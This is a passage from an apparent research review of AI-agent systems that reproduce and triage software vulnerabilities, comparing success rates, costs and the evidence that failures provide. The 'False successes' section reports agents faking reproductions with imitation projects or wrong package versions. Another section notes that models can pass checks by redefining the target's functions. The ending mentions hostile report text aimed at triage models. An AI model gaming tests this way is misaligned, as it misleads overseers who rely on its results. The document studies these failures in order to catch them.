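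One of its successes was with Lunary, an open-source web application that deleted datasets without checking who had made the request. The checking program added a dataset to Lunary's database, ran the script, and then checked whether the dataset was gone. The critic had rejected earlier versions of this check because they used a mock server. The whole run cost $1.68 and took 20 minutes.

CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, all in software with public source code, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. The CVEs are newer than the training data of o3 and o4-mini, the OpenAI models it mainly uses, so the answers could not have been in that data. Each CVE got up to three runs. A second run often succeeds where the first failed, for instance after an agent damaged its own environment with a wrong setting.

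### A single agent in 2025 and in 2026

The developers also removed parts of the system and repeated the test on 15 CVEs.

| Version | CVEs reproduced, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 15 |
| No agent to plan the setup | 13 |
| No condensed summary | 9 |
| No critic for the final check | 8 |
| No feedback after failures | 5 |
| One o3 agent doing everything | 0 |

The full system has a perfect score because the developers picked CVEs that it had already reproduced in its first three runs. No other version could do better, and a fresh run of the full system might have missed a few too. The single agent also received no feedback and could make only 100 tool calls, while each of CVE-GENIE's four tool-using agents could make 60. Its score of zero shows that one 2025 agent with that budget could not reproduce even fairly easy cases, but not how much of the gap comes from dividing the work.

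Nguyen and colleagues obtained a very different result with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap 2026 model, on 110 of the 841 CVEs in CVE-GENIE's set. One agent did everything from reading the advisory to writing the test, and a second agent reran the test and judged it. The first agent reproduced 60 of the 110 CVEs (55%) at an average cost of $0.73.

Their test was easier in several ways. They kept only Linux software with a public proof of concept, and the agent had documentation, ready-made tools and 23 worked examples. CVE-GENIE's developers had also published their scripts, so the newer model may have seen some of the answers in training. But the result shows that reproduction doesn't need a team of agents. The NICE agent could run its test, see the outcome and revise. In the removal tests, losing such feedback hurt CVE-GENIE more than any other change except replacing the whole system with one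 agent.

### Success rates in other pipelines

*Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) leads GPT-4o through a fixed series of steps to produce a single script that builds the environment and runs the test. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TAILOR, a multi-agent system that first sorts CVEs by whether they affect web applications. For those that do, it creates the necessary user accounts and data before trying to trigger the flaw.

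| System | Main model | CVEs tested | Reproduced | Cost per CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE | o3 and o4-mini | 841 with public source code | 428 (51%) | $2.77 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 102, open source | 71 (70%) | about $0.50 |
| TAILOR | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 200, mostly web applications | 112 (56%) | $2.79 |
| NICE | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 110 on Linux with a public proof of concept | 60 (55%) | $0.73 |

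Of the 71 successes with GPT-4o, seven needed a brief hint from a person and four needed a person to confirm the result, so 60 needed no human help.

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the systems, because they depend heavily on which CVEs were chosen. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 82.9% and 54.3% for the same system on two benchmarks.

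He and colleagues tested TAILOR on 89 CVEs from CVE-GENIE's set, 79 of which CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce. TAILOR reproduced 34 of those 79 but missed two of the ten that CVE-GENIE had reproduced. TAILOR had a newer model and a larger budget as well as a different design, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. The cause hardly matters for triage, because a team that had taken CVE-GENIE's 79 failures as evidence that the flaws were not real would have been wrong about at least 34 of them.

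### Why attempts fail

CVE-GENIE failed on 413 CVEs. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on a related system, reports that 110 of these attempts failed during setup, 198 ran out of time or money, and 52 hit other errors in the virtual machine or the model. These causes account for all but 53 of the failures and give little evidence of whether the flaws are real.

Building the environment is the main obstacle. In a test of CVE-GENIE's stages on 60 CVEs, the agents built 32 of the projects, triggered the flaw in 16 of those, and wrote a valid check for 15. TAILOR also failed most often during the build, with 52 of its 88 failures there, 16 while triggering the flaw and 20 at verification.

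The success rate therefore varies widely with the type of software. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of flaws in libraries, which often install with one command, compared with 45% in web applications, 18% in desktop applications and one of 13 in blockchain software. It failed on every CVE in Discourse, a web application whose README file only links to instructions on another site. The agents could not open the link and used up their budget exploring the code.

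Missing detail in the public record is another cause. On the 15 easy CVEs, removing the advisory cut the number reproduced to 11, removing the patch cut it to 10, and leaving only the CVE description cut it to 9. A published proof of concept helps too. Across the 25 most common types of weakness, CVE-GENIE's counts add up to a success rate of 56% with one and 43% without. (The paper also states that 54% of the reproduced CVEs had none, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.)

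Public descriptions of a flaw can also be wrong or incomplete. Lotfi and colleagues tried to reproduce a flaw in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, with an input just over the size given in the CVE description. The input did not trigger the flaw, and the published proof of concept turned out to use a much larger one. A flaw in the file-transfer library libcurl exists only in builds that use an Apple component, so it could not be reproduced in a Linux container, but the CVE summary does not mention this requirement.

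Their first attempt on sudo, a tool that runs commands with administrator rights, failed because the container installed a version that Debian had already patched, as Ubuntu had done with NumPy. The package's version number, 1.9.5p2, falls inside the affected range and did not reveal the fix. The same script worked once they built an unpatched version from the original source. An automated pipeline that stopped at the first result would have recorded a real vulnerability as not reproducible.

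These systems cannot reproduce some flaws. CVE-GENIE works from the command line, so it cannot reproduce flaws that need clicks in a graphical interface, or use a proof of concept that exists only as a video. TAILOR does not cover Windows, mobile devices or hardware. Lotfi and colleagues left out closed-source products from companies such as Microsoft and Cisco because the code and test environments are hard to obtain. The rates in the table are therefore weak evidence about such products, although a company's scanner may report many flaws in them. Models can also refuse to help, as Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently did in the same study when asked to write exploit code.

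### False successes

An agent told to make a test pass may do so without reproducing the vulnerability. CVE-GENIE's developers found three recurring mistakes in the logs of its setup agents. When a build failed, some agents wrote a small imitation of the project and tested that. Others installed the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one, or assumed without checking that a server had started.

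The critic agents look for these patterns, and they are better at rejecting bad work than at getting it fixed. Agents usually corrected small omissions after one round of comments, but they were still submitting imitation projects after five. The critics also reject some valid reproductions, but their strictness may be justified. In tests that removed the critic for the final check, the system got only 8 of the 15 CVEs right, and the other seven correspond to the reported 47% rate of false reproductions.

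The agent's attempt to reproduce a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that breaks database queries into their parts, shows the kind of mistake such a critic has to catch. In versions before 0.5.0, certain inputs make the library's code call itself repeatedly until Python raises a RecursionError, which an attacker could use to crash a service. The agent's first checking program counted the flaw as reproduced if the test program failed and its output contained the word "RecursionError". Any program that printed that word and then failed would have passed, even if sqlparse wasn't installed. The check also had a 20-second limit, so it could have missed a real error that took longer.

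To count as evidence, the check had to establish that the installed version of sqlparse was vulnerable, that Python had actually raised the error, and that the error came from inside sqlparse. The critic rejected the first attempt. The second attempt confirmed the version number, caught the error itself instead of searching for its name, and required sqlparse's own file to appear in the traceback.

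In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write demonstrations for 20 known flaws in Java projects. In 338 runs, 116 demonstrations passed the automatic checks, which included printing a success message. The researchers then traced which code each of these had executed and compared it with the location of the flaw, known from the patch. Of the 116, 51 (44%) never ran the vulnerable code. The other 65 may also include some false successes, since a program can run the faulty lines without triggering the fault.

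Rerunning the demonstration catches some of these cases. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a checking agent that copies the demonstration into a fresh workspace, runs it again and collects its own evidence. He and colleagues reran 51 of TAILOR's claimed effects and reproduced 36. The other 15 may still be real, because an attack on a web application can depend on accounts and data that a rerun does not recreate exactly. But a maintainer could not confirm them by running the demonstration.

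### Keeping the check away from the agent

In CVE-GENIE, an LLM writes the check and another LLM judges it. Oke and colleagues use a stricter design that gives the agent no control over the check. The agent and the target application run on separate machines, with an independent checking service next to the application. Before the test, the service plants random values in places that only a successful attack could reach, such as a protected file or a database entry. The agent passes only by returning the planted value, which it cannot guess. The system proved 10 of 25 published flaws in web applications this way. This is a lower rate than the others, though the agent had no published proof of concept to copy.

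Nguyen and colleagues let the agent write the test scenario but require it to express success through a fixed set of ready-made checks, such as whether an ordinary user now has administrator rights or whether a file contains a given text. A reviewer can read the check without understanding the attack. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 12 of the 60 successes by hand and found none that was false. This is encouraging, but 12 clean cases are still compatible with a false-success rate of up to about 22%.

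SmartPoC, a system for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), bases its verdict on what happens during execution rather than on a model's opinion. *SmartPoC* (2025) reports that experts upheld about 98% of the system's confirmations on two test sets. The paper warns that an LLM can still pass by changing the target, for example by redefining one of its functions, and that automatic filters may miss subtle changes.

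Running the same test on the patched version helps with all of these designs. If the test still passes, it is measuring something other than the flaw. For sqlparse, the patched version is 0.5.0, and the version check has to be removed from the test first because it would make the test fail on 0.5.0 whether or not the test detects the flaw. Where no patch exists yet, as with most new reports, a harmless comparison can partly replace this control. For instance, to show that one user can read another's files, TAILOR also has to show that the application normally refuses such requests.

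### What a success establishes

A sound reproduction shows that the flaw exists in one build with one configuration. That answers a maintainer's hardest question about an unconfirmed report, which is whether the flaw is real. A security team handling a published CVE mainly needs to know whether its own system is affected, and a reproduction on a different build does not establish that.

A test program could trigger the NumPy overflow by calling the faulty function directly with negative dimensions, but that would not answer the developers' objection about who can create such dimensions. Similarly, triggering the Brotli flaw in the standalone library would not change the verdict on a MongoDB server that never passes an attacker's data to Brotli.

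How closely the test resembles a real attack therefore matters. Calling a function directly is the weakest test. Attacking a running application over the network, as Oke and colleagues require, also shows that the input still triggers the flaw after the application has processed it. Only a test on a copy of the organisation's own system, with its settings and access rules, shows whether the attack would work there. The team has to isolate that copy because the demonstration may come from a stranger. In AnyPoC's checker, an LLM judges whether real users or attackers could produce the triggering conditions, but that judgement is not an observation in the way that a crash is.

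Reproduction can also correct the public record. An agent with a working test for the NumPy flaw could run it on versions 1.18, 1.21.5 and 1.22.0. If the test triggered the flaw in the first two but not the third, that would show that the databases listing 1.19 were wrong.

### What a failure establishes

A failed attempt to reproduce a vulnerability is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose a maintainer thinks a report has a 50% chance of being real, and the pipeline reproduces half of all real flaws and never reproduces a false one. Out of 100 such reports, 50 are real and the pipeline reproduces 25 of them. The other 75 attempts fail, and 25 of those concern real flaws. By Bayes' rule, a failure therefore lowers the chance that the report is real from 50% to only 33%.

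In general form, with p for the probability before the test and s for the share of real flaws that the pipeline reproduces:

probability after a failure = p(1 − s) ÷ (1 − p·s)

The value of s depends on the software and on how far the attempt got. The table uses rates from CVE-GENIE and TAILOR and sets p to 50% throughout.

| Situation | Real flaws reproduced | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
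| CVE-GENIE, desktop application | 18% | 45% |
| CVE-GENIE, all software | 51% | 33% |
| CVE-GENIE, library | 73% | 21% |
| TAILOR, environment built and checked | 76% | 20% |

The last row excludes the 52 CVEs for which TAILOR never finished the environment, leaving 112 successes out of 148. A failure in that row is stronger evidence that a vulnerability isn't real, because a broken setup, one common cause of failure, is mostly ruled out. The probability after a failure also depends on the starting probability. With s at 50%, a published CVE that starts at 90% likely to be real is still 82% likely after a failure, while a doubtful report that starts at 10% drops to about 5%.

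Repeating a failed attempt adds less evidence than it may seem to, because the same pipeline tends to fail for the same reason each time. For example, a flaw that needs Apple's component will not reproduce in a Linux container, however many times the pipeline tries. A second failure would lower the 33% to 20% only if the attempts were independent.

The assumption that false reports never reproduce also needs checking. The four pipelines compared above ran only on published CVEs, nearly all of which are presumably real, so their results cannot show how often they would wrongly confirm an invented flaw. If they did so 5% of the time, a successful reproduction would raise the probability that a report is real from 50% to 91%, but from 10% to only 53%. Maintainers who receive many invented reports are closer to the 10% case, and for them, how reliably a pipeline rejects invented flaws matters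 more than how often it reproduces real ones.

A pipeline should therefore record the stage at which an attempt stopped, along with the result. A failed build normally leaves the probability that the vulnerability is real about where it was, while a failure to reproduce it with the version confirmed and the service running justifies lowering that probability. However, if the build fails because the version or function named in the report does not exist, that is strong evidence that a person or a model made the report up.

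## Measurements from systems in use

The reproduction tests ran on published CVEs, nearly all of them real. A company with a bug bounty programme also receives reports that are mistaken or invented. Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, has a record of its engineers' decisions on more than 3,300 bug bounty reports, so it could compare an AI triage system's decisions with theirs. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the system and the comparison in unusual detail.

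The reports arrive through HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounty programmes for companies. Elastic used to receive 600 to 850 a year. In the first half of 2026 it received over 1,390, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so the reports from those six months would take 700 to 1,400 hours, roughly one engineer's full working time for the period.

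### How Elastic's system handles a report

HackerOne's own AI reads each report first, and Elastic's system takes only the reports that it marks for validation. Anthropic's Claude then works through eight stages:

1. Summarise the claim, including the product, the version and the supposed impact.
2. Decide whether the behaviour is a security flaw or the product working as designed.
3. Judge whether a realistic attacker could use the flaw.
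4. Check that Elastic still maintains the product and version.
5. Work out a CVSS 3.1 score independently of the researcher's.
6. Decide whether the system can reproduce the flaw, and in which environment.
7. Recommend reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it, or asking the researcher for more information.
8. Re-examine the analysis for signs that it has copied the researcher's framing, and compare it with similar past reports.

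No code runs in this phase. A reviewer agent then checks the result. If the recommendation is to reproduce the flaw, a separate machine sets up the affected Elastic products, follows the researcher's steps and interprets the outcome. The system posts all of this as an internal comment on HackerOne, and an engineer makes the final decision on every report.

Elastic considers stage three the most important. In this stage, Claude has to identify the realistic attacker, who could be anyone from an anonymous internet user to the administrator of a cluster of servers. It then has to determine whether that person already has access equivalent to what the attack would give them, and whether the attack needs a setting that is off by default. NumPy's developers made the same kind of argument when they disputed CVE-2021-41496.

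### Rules that a general model would not know

Many of the reports describe features that work as designed, and a general-purpose model has no way of knowing what Elastic intended. The engineers therefore wrote their knowledge down as rules:

- Several Elasticsearch features fetch data from web addresses by design. A report that a feature can make the server send requests is valid only if someone can get around the list of permitted addresses, or if an ordinary user can trigger requests that only an administrator should be able to make.
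- A single crafted request that exhausts the server's memory is a valid flaw. Thousands of requests that overwhelm it are outside the programme, and about 40% of the denial-of-service reports describe this.
- Source code and version numbers are not secrets when the product is open source.
- Each category of flaw has a historical acceptance rate. Some rates are below 10% and others above 50%, and the system demands more evidence where the rate is low.

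Elastic found that adding acceptance rates, the share of reports in each category that engineers accept, improved accuracy more than any other change. Bayes' rule shows why the effect is so large. Suppose a report's details are ten times as likely to appear in a valid report as in an invalid one. If engineers accept half of the reports in its category, the report is 91% likely to be valid. If they accept 5%, it is only 34% likely to be valid, which is too low to justify accepting it.

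A researcher who finds a real flaw in a category full of bad reports is at a disadvantage, because that report needs better evidence than others do. The rates also reflect past mistakes. If Elastic's engineers used to dismiss a type of flaw too readily, its rate is too low, and the system will be too strict with new reports of that type while agreeing closely with the old decisions.

### A reviewer that looks at the report first

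Early versions of the system adopted the vulnerability report's language without checking it in over 30% of analyses. For instance, if a researcher called a finding critical, the analysis tended to start from that rating. Elastic considers this the largest source of wrong triage decisions by both people and AI.

The reviewer agent is meant to counter it. The reviewer is Claude with a separate set of instructions, and it starts with the original report but not the analysis. It reads the analysis only after working out its own CVSS score. It then challenges the assumed attacker, checks that the analysis applied the rules correctly, and looks for wording or scores that match the researcher's too closely. It can agree, adjust particular metrics, or disagree. If it disagrees, the system stops and gives an engineer both opinions.

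In Elastic's tests, the reviewer flagged inflated scores, missed rules and anchoring on the researcher's claims in roughly 15% of cases. Elastic does not say how many of these objections were right, or how often the analyses still copy a report's framing with the checks in place. Hiding the analysis from the reviewer avoids the problem Tsegai and colleagues found, in which a model reviewing its own decision in the same context did more harm than good. But both agents are Claude, and both start from a report written by someone hoping for a reward. If the reviewer read the product's source code before the report, it would have some evidence that the researcher had not selected.

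### Five rounds of calibration

Elastic developed the rules on a stratified sample of 300 past reports, drawing set numbers from different groups. In each round, the team ran the system, examined every report it had wrongly accepted or rejected, and added rules. One new rule distinguishes a user who gets past the limits of their role, which is a valid finding, from an administrator who reaches something administrators are already allowed to see.

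Five rounds raised accuracy on the sample from 75% to 84%, and precision from 52% to 68%. Accuracy here means agreement with the engineers' decisions. When the team ran the system on the full history of 3,317 reports, it found errors that had not been visible in the sample. The system accepted too many reports of injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a program's input, and rejected too many of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser.

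The team fixed these problems by adding past reports to the prompt as worked examples and by setting separate thresholds for each category. It also had to reorganise the rules, because Claude gave less weight to existing rules whenever the team added new ones.

Elastic's system agreed with the engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. With that many reports, chance would move the figure by only two or three points either way. A larger concern is that the team may have already used the same reports to develop the system. Elastic describes the 3,317 reports as its entire history, so they probably include the 764, and it does not say that it kept any aside. If the 764 were included, the team had tuned the rules to the same reports it used for the test, and some of them may even have been worked examples in the prompt. It would be safer to tune the system on reports up to a certain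 date and score it on later ones, as Dixit and colleagues did with CVE records.

### How many real flaws it would reject

A system that rejects every report agrees with the engineers whenever they rejected one too. If 20% of reports are valid, it scores 80%, only five points below Elastic's figure, without finding a single flaw. Elastic publishes no recall, but for the 300-report sample we can calculate it from the accuracy and precision if we know the share of valid reports:

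recall = precision × (valid share + accuracy − 1) ÷ (valid share × (2 × precision − 1))

With 84% accuracy and 68% precision, the answer depends heavily on that share.

| Valid reports in the sample | Agreement from rejecting everything | Recall | Real flaws rejected, per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 38% | 124 |
| 25% | 75% | 68% | 80 |
| 30% | 70% | 88% | 36 |

Elastic doesn't give the share of valid reports either, but we can estimate it fairly closely from its pre-calibration figures. Precision was 52%, so the system accepted almost as many invalid reports as valid ones, and its 75% accuracy must be close to what rejecting every report would have achieved. This puts the valid share between 25% and 27%. Recall after calibration was then between 68% and 77%, or between about 60% and 87% if we allow for rounding in the published percentages.

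Here are two sets of counts that fit all four published figures for the 300 reports:

| | Before: accepted (correctly) | Before: real flaws rejected | After: accepted (correctly) | After: real flaws rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If 78 were valid | 75 (39) | 39 | 84 (57) | 21 |
| If 80 were valid | 125 (65) | 15 | 90 (61) | 19 |

In the first case, calibration nearly halved the number of real flaws the system rejected. In the second, it halved the false alarms but made the system reject four more real flaws. The calculation assumes that Elastic treated each decision as a yes or no and used the same 300 reports throughout. It does not apply to the 764 reports, for which Elastic gives no precision.

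The system would probably have recommended rejecting about a quarter of the real flaws in the sample. Elastic argues that accuracy affects only efficiency, not safety, because a person reviews every report before anything happens. That holds if engineers examine a recommended rejection as carefully as they would the bare report, but then they save little time on it. Engineers who skim the rejections to save time will miss some of those flaws.

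Elastic also writes that the 15% of reports on which the system and the engineers differ go straight to people. The system cannot do this, because nobody knows which reports those are until an engineer has decided. It can only pick out reports on which its two agents disagree, and both agents may be wrong about the same report.

### Why live agreement could mislead

At the time of the post, the system had been handling live reports for several weeks. Elastic promised to publish the system's accuracy in production once it had enough reports, and said this was the number that mattered. However, an agreement rate from production will be hard to interpret because it changes with the mixture of reports, even if the system itself does not change.

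The next table scales the case above with 80 valid reports to 1,000 submissions. In that case, the system accepts 76% of valid reports and 13% of invalid ones. The second row shows what happens if there are a large number of invented reports. The third shows what happens if HackerOne's AI first removes 500 invalid reports that Elastic's system would also have rejected.

| Mixture | Valid reports | Agreement | Precision | Real flaws rejected |
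|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the sample | 267 | 84% | 68% | 63 |
| Many more invented reports | 100 | 86% | 39% | 24 |
| Sample after HackerOne's filter | 267 of the remaining 500 | 68% | 68% | 63 |

Agreement rises when many invented reports arrive, even though most of the accepted reports are then worthless. It falls by 16 points when the filter runs first, although the system makes exactly the same mistakes. Elastic does not say what share of reports HackerOne's AI removes or how often it removes a real flaw, and Elastic's own figures would not include flaws lost at that stage.

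The number of real flaws that the system rejects would be more informative. Elastic could estimate it by having engineers review a random sample of rejected reports without seeing the system's comments. In the first row of the table, 63 of the 700 reports that the system rejects are real, or 9%. At that rate, a sample of 200 rejections would contain about 18 real flaws, enough for a rough estimate, and would take an engineer 100 to 200 hours to review.

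### Rejected, reproduced and confirmed

Elastic's system recommends rejecting roughly 70% of reports at the analysis stage, which matches the calculated counts of 69% to 75% of the sample. About 40% of the reports that pass go on to reproduction, and about half of those attempts confirm the flaw. Out of 1,000 reports, the system would reject 700, try to reproduce 120 and confirm 60. But according to Elastic's cost table, reproduction runs on about 30% of all reports, which would mean 300 attempts and 150 confirmations. Elastic does not explain the difference. The lower figures fit the design better, since the system also accepts some reports as theoretical and sends others back with questions.

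Elastic only has to build its own products, so it avoids the main obstacle that CVE-GENIE and TAILOR ran into. It keeps six ready-made configurations, such as Elasticsearch alone or with the Kibana dashboard, and the analysis picks one. When an attempt to reproduce a flaw fails, it is often because the researcher tested an old, unpatched version or reported behaviour that is normal for their settings. Elastic describes the result as a concrete yes or no, but some failures will come from the system's limits. For example, it cannot yet automatically reproduce flaws that need several steps in a browser.

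Analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report and reproduction adds $0.80 to $4.90, mostly for the use of Claude. The average would be $0.60 to $1.74 if the system reproduces 12% of reports and $0.74 to $2.62 if it reproduces 30%, so the headline figure of $2 is towards the top of the range. Even at $2, the reports from the first half of 2026 would cost less than $2,800. The engineers' time matters far more, since spending ten minutes reading and checking each comment would take them about 230 hours. Elastic expects decisions within minutes but has not published a measurement.

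### Microsoft's time savings with Vuln.AI

Microsoft's *Vuln.AI* describes two agents that the company's IT department uses to triage published CVEs for its 25,000 network devices. A research agent reads suppliers' feeds and a public vulnerability database, compares each new CVE with the devices' hardware models and operating systems, and lists the devices it identifies as affected. Security engineers check and approve the list. Network engineers can then ask an interactive agent which devices a CVE affects and what to do about them.

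Microsoft reports a 70% reduction in "time to vulnerability insights", and one of its principal security engineers, Vincent Bersagol, says triage time fell by over 50%. Microsoft does not say how many CVEs it timed, over what period, or how long the work took before.

The two percentages may also measure different things. Suppose a CVE waits 16 hours for an engineer, who then spends four hours on it, for a total of 20 hours. With the agents, the answer arrives after six hours, including two that an engineer spends checking it. Elapsed time has fallen by 70%, but the engineer's work has fallen by only 50%. Cutting elapsed time matters most when attackers are already using the flaw, and cutting the engineer's work matters most when the team has too few people.

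Microsoft also says that the system identifies vulnerable devices more accurately than before, but gives no figure. Leaving an affected device off the list is a worse mistake than including an unaffected one, because an engineer who checks the list sees only the devices on it. If a supplier's advisory gave too narrow a range of versions, as MITRE's record did for NumPy, the research agent could omit every device running a version missing from that range. To measure such omissions, engineers would have to make their own lists for a sample of CVEs before looking at the agent's.

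### Counting the flaws that an agent finds

The GitHub Security Lab, which looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, has published counts of confirmed flaws rather than percentages. Its Taskflow Agent began as a triage tool for alerts from CodeQL, a program that searches source code for risky patterns. GitHub reports finding about 30 real vulnerabilities among these alerts since August 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.5, already an old model at the time.

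A taskflow is a file that lists small tasks for a model to do in order. Many of the alerts concerned GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automatic jobs, such as tests on newly submitted code. One task finds which events start the flagged job and what privileges it has, another examines where an outsider's text could enter, and a third looks for other jobs that call it. Each task writes notes with exact files and line numbers to a database. Later tasks reject the alert if, for example, the job is switched off or has no privileges worth stealing. A final check rejects reports with missing or inconsistent information, and a researcher reviews the rest.

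The agent could only fetch and search files, and it did not test any exploits. The lab calls the results fairly accurate but does not say how many alerts went in, how many the agent rejected, or how many of the rejected ones were real. The count of 30 therefore shows that the method finds flaws, but not its precision or recall. The lab also chose types of alert for which clear instructions are easy to write, and the agent may do worse on others.

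The taskflows can reuse people's reasons for dismissing earlier alerts in the same project, whereas Elastic's system does not yet learn from its engineers' decisions. In one case, a researcher's note about a custom permission check led the agent to dismiss a new alert correctly. But the agent could also apply a wrong or outdated reason to new alerts, for example after a developer removes the permission check that the note describes.

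The lab later turned the tool into a general auditing agent. The agent first asks a model to suggest likely types of flaw in each part of a program, then has the model check each suggestion in a fresh context. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* reports more than 80 flaws, about 20 of which were public by then. In Rocket.Chat, a chat application, the agent found that one login service accepted any password. The code called the password check but did not wait for the result, and the programming language treated the pending result as "true". Stubbings (2026), in *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities*, reports more flaws found with the same agent.

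These counts depend on how many times someone runs the tool. GitHub says a second run on the same code can give entirely different results, and advises running the tool more than once, perhaps with different models. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe, much as a failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw doesn't exist.

The lab's most impressive figure is that 95% of its reports lead to a fix, according to its researcher Peter Stöckli in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*. Stöckli attributes this to what people do after the agent has finished. A researcher validates every report, adds code that demonstrates the flaw, sends the report from a personal account, answers questions and helps test the fix. The 95% is the success rate of the whole process, and it would be much the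 same if the agent produced ten false alarms for every real flaw, as long as the researchers caught them.

### Microsoft's MDASH

A Microsoft system codenamed MDASH looks for new flaws in source code and then triages its own findings. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes more than 100 specialised agents working in five stages. They map the code and its possible attackers, scan for suspected flaws, validate them, merge duplicates, and prove the remaining flaws are real by running input that triggers them. During validation, agents argue for and against each suspected flaw, much as VulAgent's validators try to disprove its hypotheses.

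Microsoft's researchers used MDASH to find 16 Windows vulnerabilities that the company disclosed in May 2026, including four critical ones that let attackers run their own code. They also ran three tests on code whose flaws they knew, to estimate how many the system misses.

| Test | Flaws found | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A private practice driver with planted flaws | 21 of 21 | 84% |
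| Windows logging driver (clfs.sys), five years of past cases | 27 of 28 | 82% |
| Windows network driver (tcpip.sys), five years of past cases | 7 of 7 | 59% |

MDASH raised no false alarms on the practice driver. For the two Windows drivers, Microsoft reports only recall, so outsiders cannot tell how many false alarms came with the 34 correct findings. Microsoft cautions that the case counts are small and that the result does not predict how many future flaws the system will find. The results also have an overlap problem like Elastic's, because Microsoft built the specialised agents by studying past CVEs and their patches and does not say whether it excluded the flaws in these two drivers. The team had also written a tool for the logging driver that constructs the log files needed to prove a flaw.

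Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) offers a rare count of the real flaws that reviewer agents threw away. It comes from CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source projects. The system receives the vulnerable code and a short description, and has to produce input that crashes the program. MDASH failed on 52 of the flaws:

- in eight cases, the scan did not find the flaw
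- in ten, the scan found it but the validators rejected it as a false alarm
- in 34, the system could not produce a crash

On CyberGym, the validators rejected ten of the 1,499 real findings that reached them, or 0.7%. VulAgent's validators rejected a far larger share of real flaws in Wang and colleagues' test. But the validators' task on CyberGym was unusually easy, because every case contains a real flaw and comes with a description of it. The benchmark also does not show how many false alarms they would let through.

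In one of the ten rejections, a correct finding was lost because the scanning agent described it too vaguely. The agent suspected that a program might use memory after releasing it, but wrote only that there was a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code" released it. The validator found no code path that would do so and rejected the finding. When Microsoft repeated the scan with newer models, GPT-5.5 identified the exact line and function that released the memory, which the validator could check. The newer models solved 19 of the 52 failed cases in that experiment, and Microsoft attributes most of the gain to more precise findings.

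By June 2026, the teams responsible for Windows, Azure (Microsoft's cloud service) and Microsoft's identity systems were using MDASH alongside their normal reviews. Microsoft lists ten more Windows flaws from that month. It does not publish how many findings its engineers received and dismissed, a figure another security team would need to plan its own workload. In September, Microsoft extended the system to US agencies (Phillips, 2026, *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*).

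### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft published results from a pilot of MDASH on other people's software. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, write that the pilot began with thousands of unfiltered AI findings and ended with 99 checked reports, sent privately to the maintainers of six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most one finding in twenty became a report.

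People did much of the filtering in a trial by Microsoft and GitHub. A Microsoft security model scanned the code and the GitHub Security Lab removed the duplicates, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. Seven Microsoft researchers then verified the findings by hand and worked out fixes before they wrote to the maintainers of projects including the image-processing program ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. The manual checks took about two days per project.

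Two days for each of six projects comes to 12 days. That is about an hour per report if one researcher worked on each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked on every project. Either way, people spent at least as long on each of these reports as Elastic's engineers spend on a typical one, although that time also included preparing the fixes and dismissing the false findings.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in released versions. This puts precision at about 56% or higher, because maintainers rarely fix a problem that doesn't exist. Some of the other 44 reports may still have been in the maintainers' queue.

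The pilot's figures do not show how much of the reduction came from removing duplicates and how much from rejecting false alarms. In AgenticVM's test, nearly all of the reduction came from removing duplicates. The pilot's figures also do not show how many of the discarded findings were real flaws. To find out, the researchers would have to check a random sample of the discarded findings as thoroughly as the 99.

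Checking the results of a security scan now takes longer than scanning the code. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports full scans of 230 of the foundation's code repositories in three days in August, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. At the pilot's pace of two days per repository, checking the results by hand would take 460 working days.

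## False and hostile evidence

Every check described so far starts from text or code that other people wrote. An outsider writes the vulnerability report, a numbering authority writes the CVE record, and a stranger may have written the proof of concept that an agent runs. Some of these people make mistakes and others try to deceive, and a pipeline needs different protection against each.

A team can measure how often accidental errors occur, and a better source will usually correct them. MITRE's version range for the NumPy flaw was wrong, but every pipeline that read it got the same wrong range. An attacker can change the wording and try again. Accidental errors at a rate of 5% would spoil one report in 20. If hostile text fooled a triage system at the same rate, an attacker who submitted 20 variants would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the attempts are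 independent. The attacker can also test the wording beforehand, because Elastic has published that it uses Claude to read its reports, and anyone can buy access to Claude.

| Evidence | Accidental error | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Report from an outsider | An invented flaw, an overstated impact | Text aimed at the triage model |
| Published proof of concept | Code that does not work | Malware |
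| Source code | An outdated comment | A comment that falsely vouches for a safety check |
| Internal documents | An old network diagram | Possible only for someone with inside access |

### Mistakes and exaggeration

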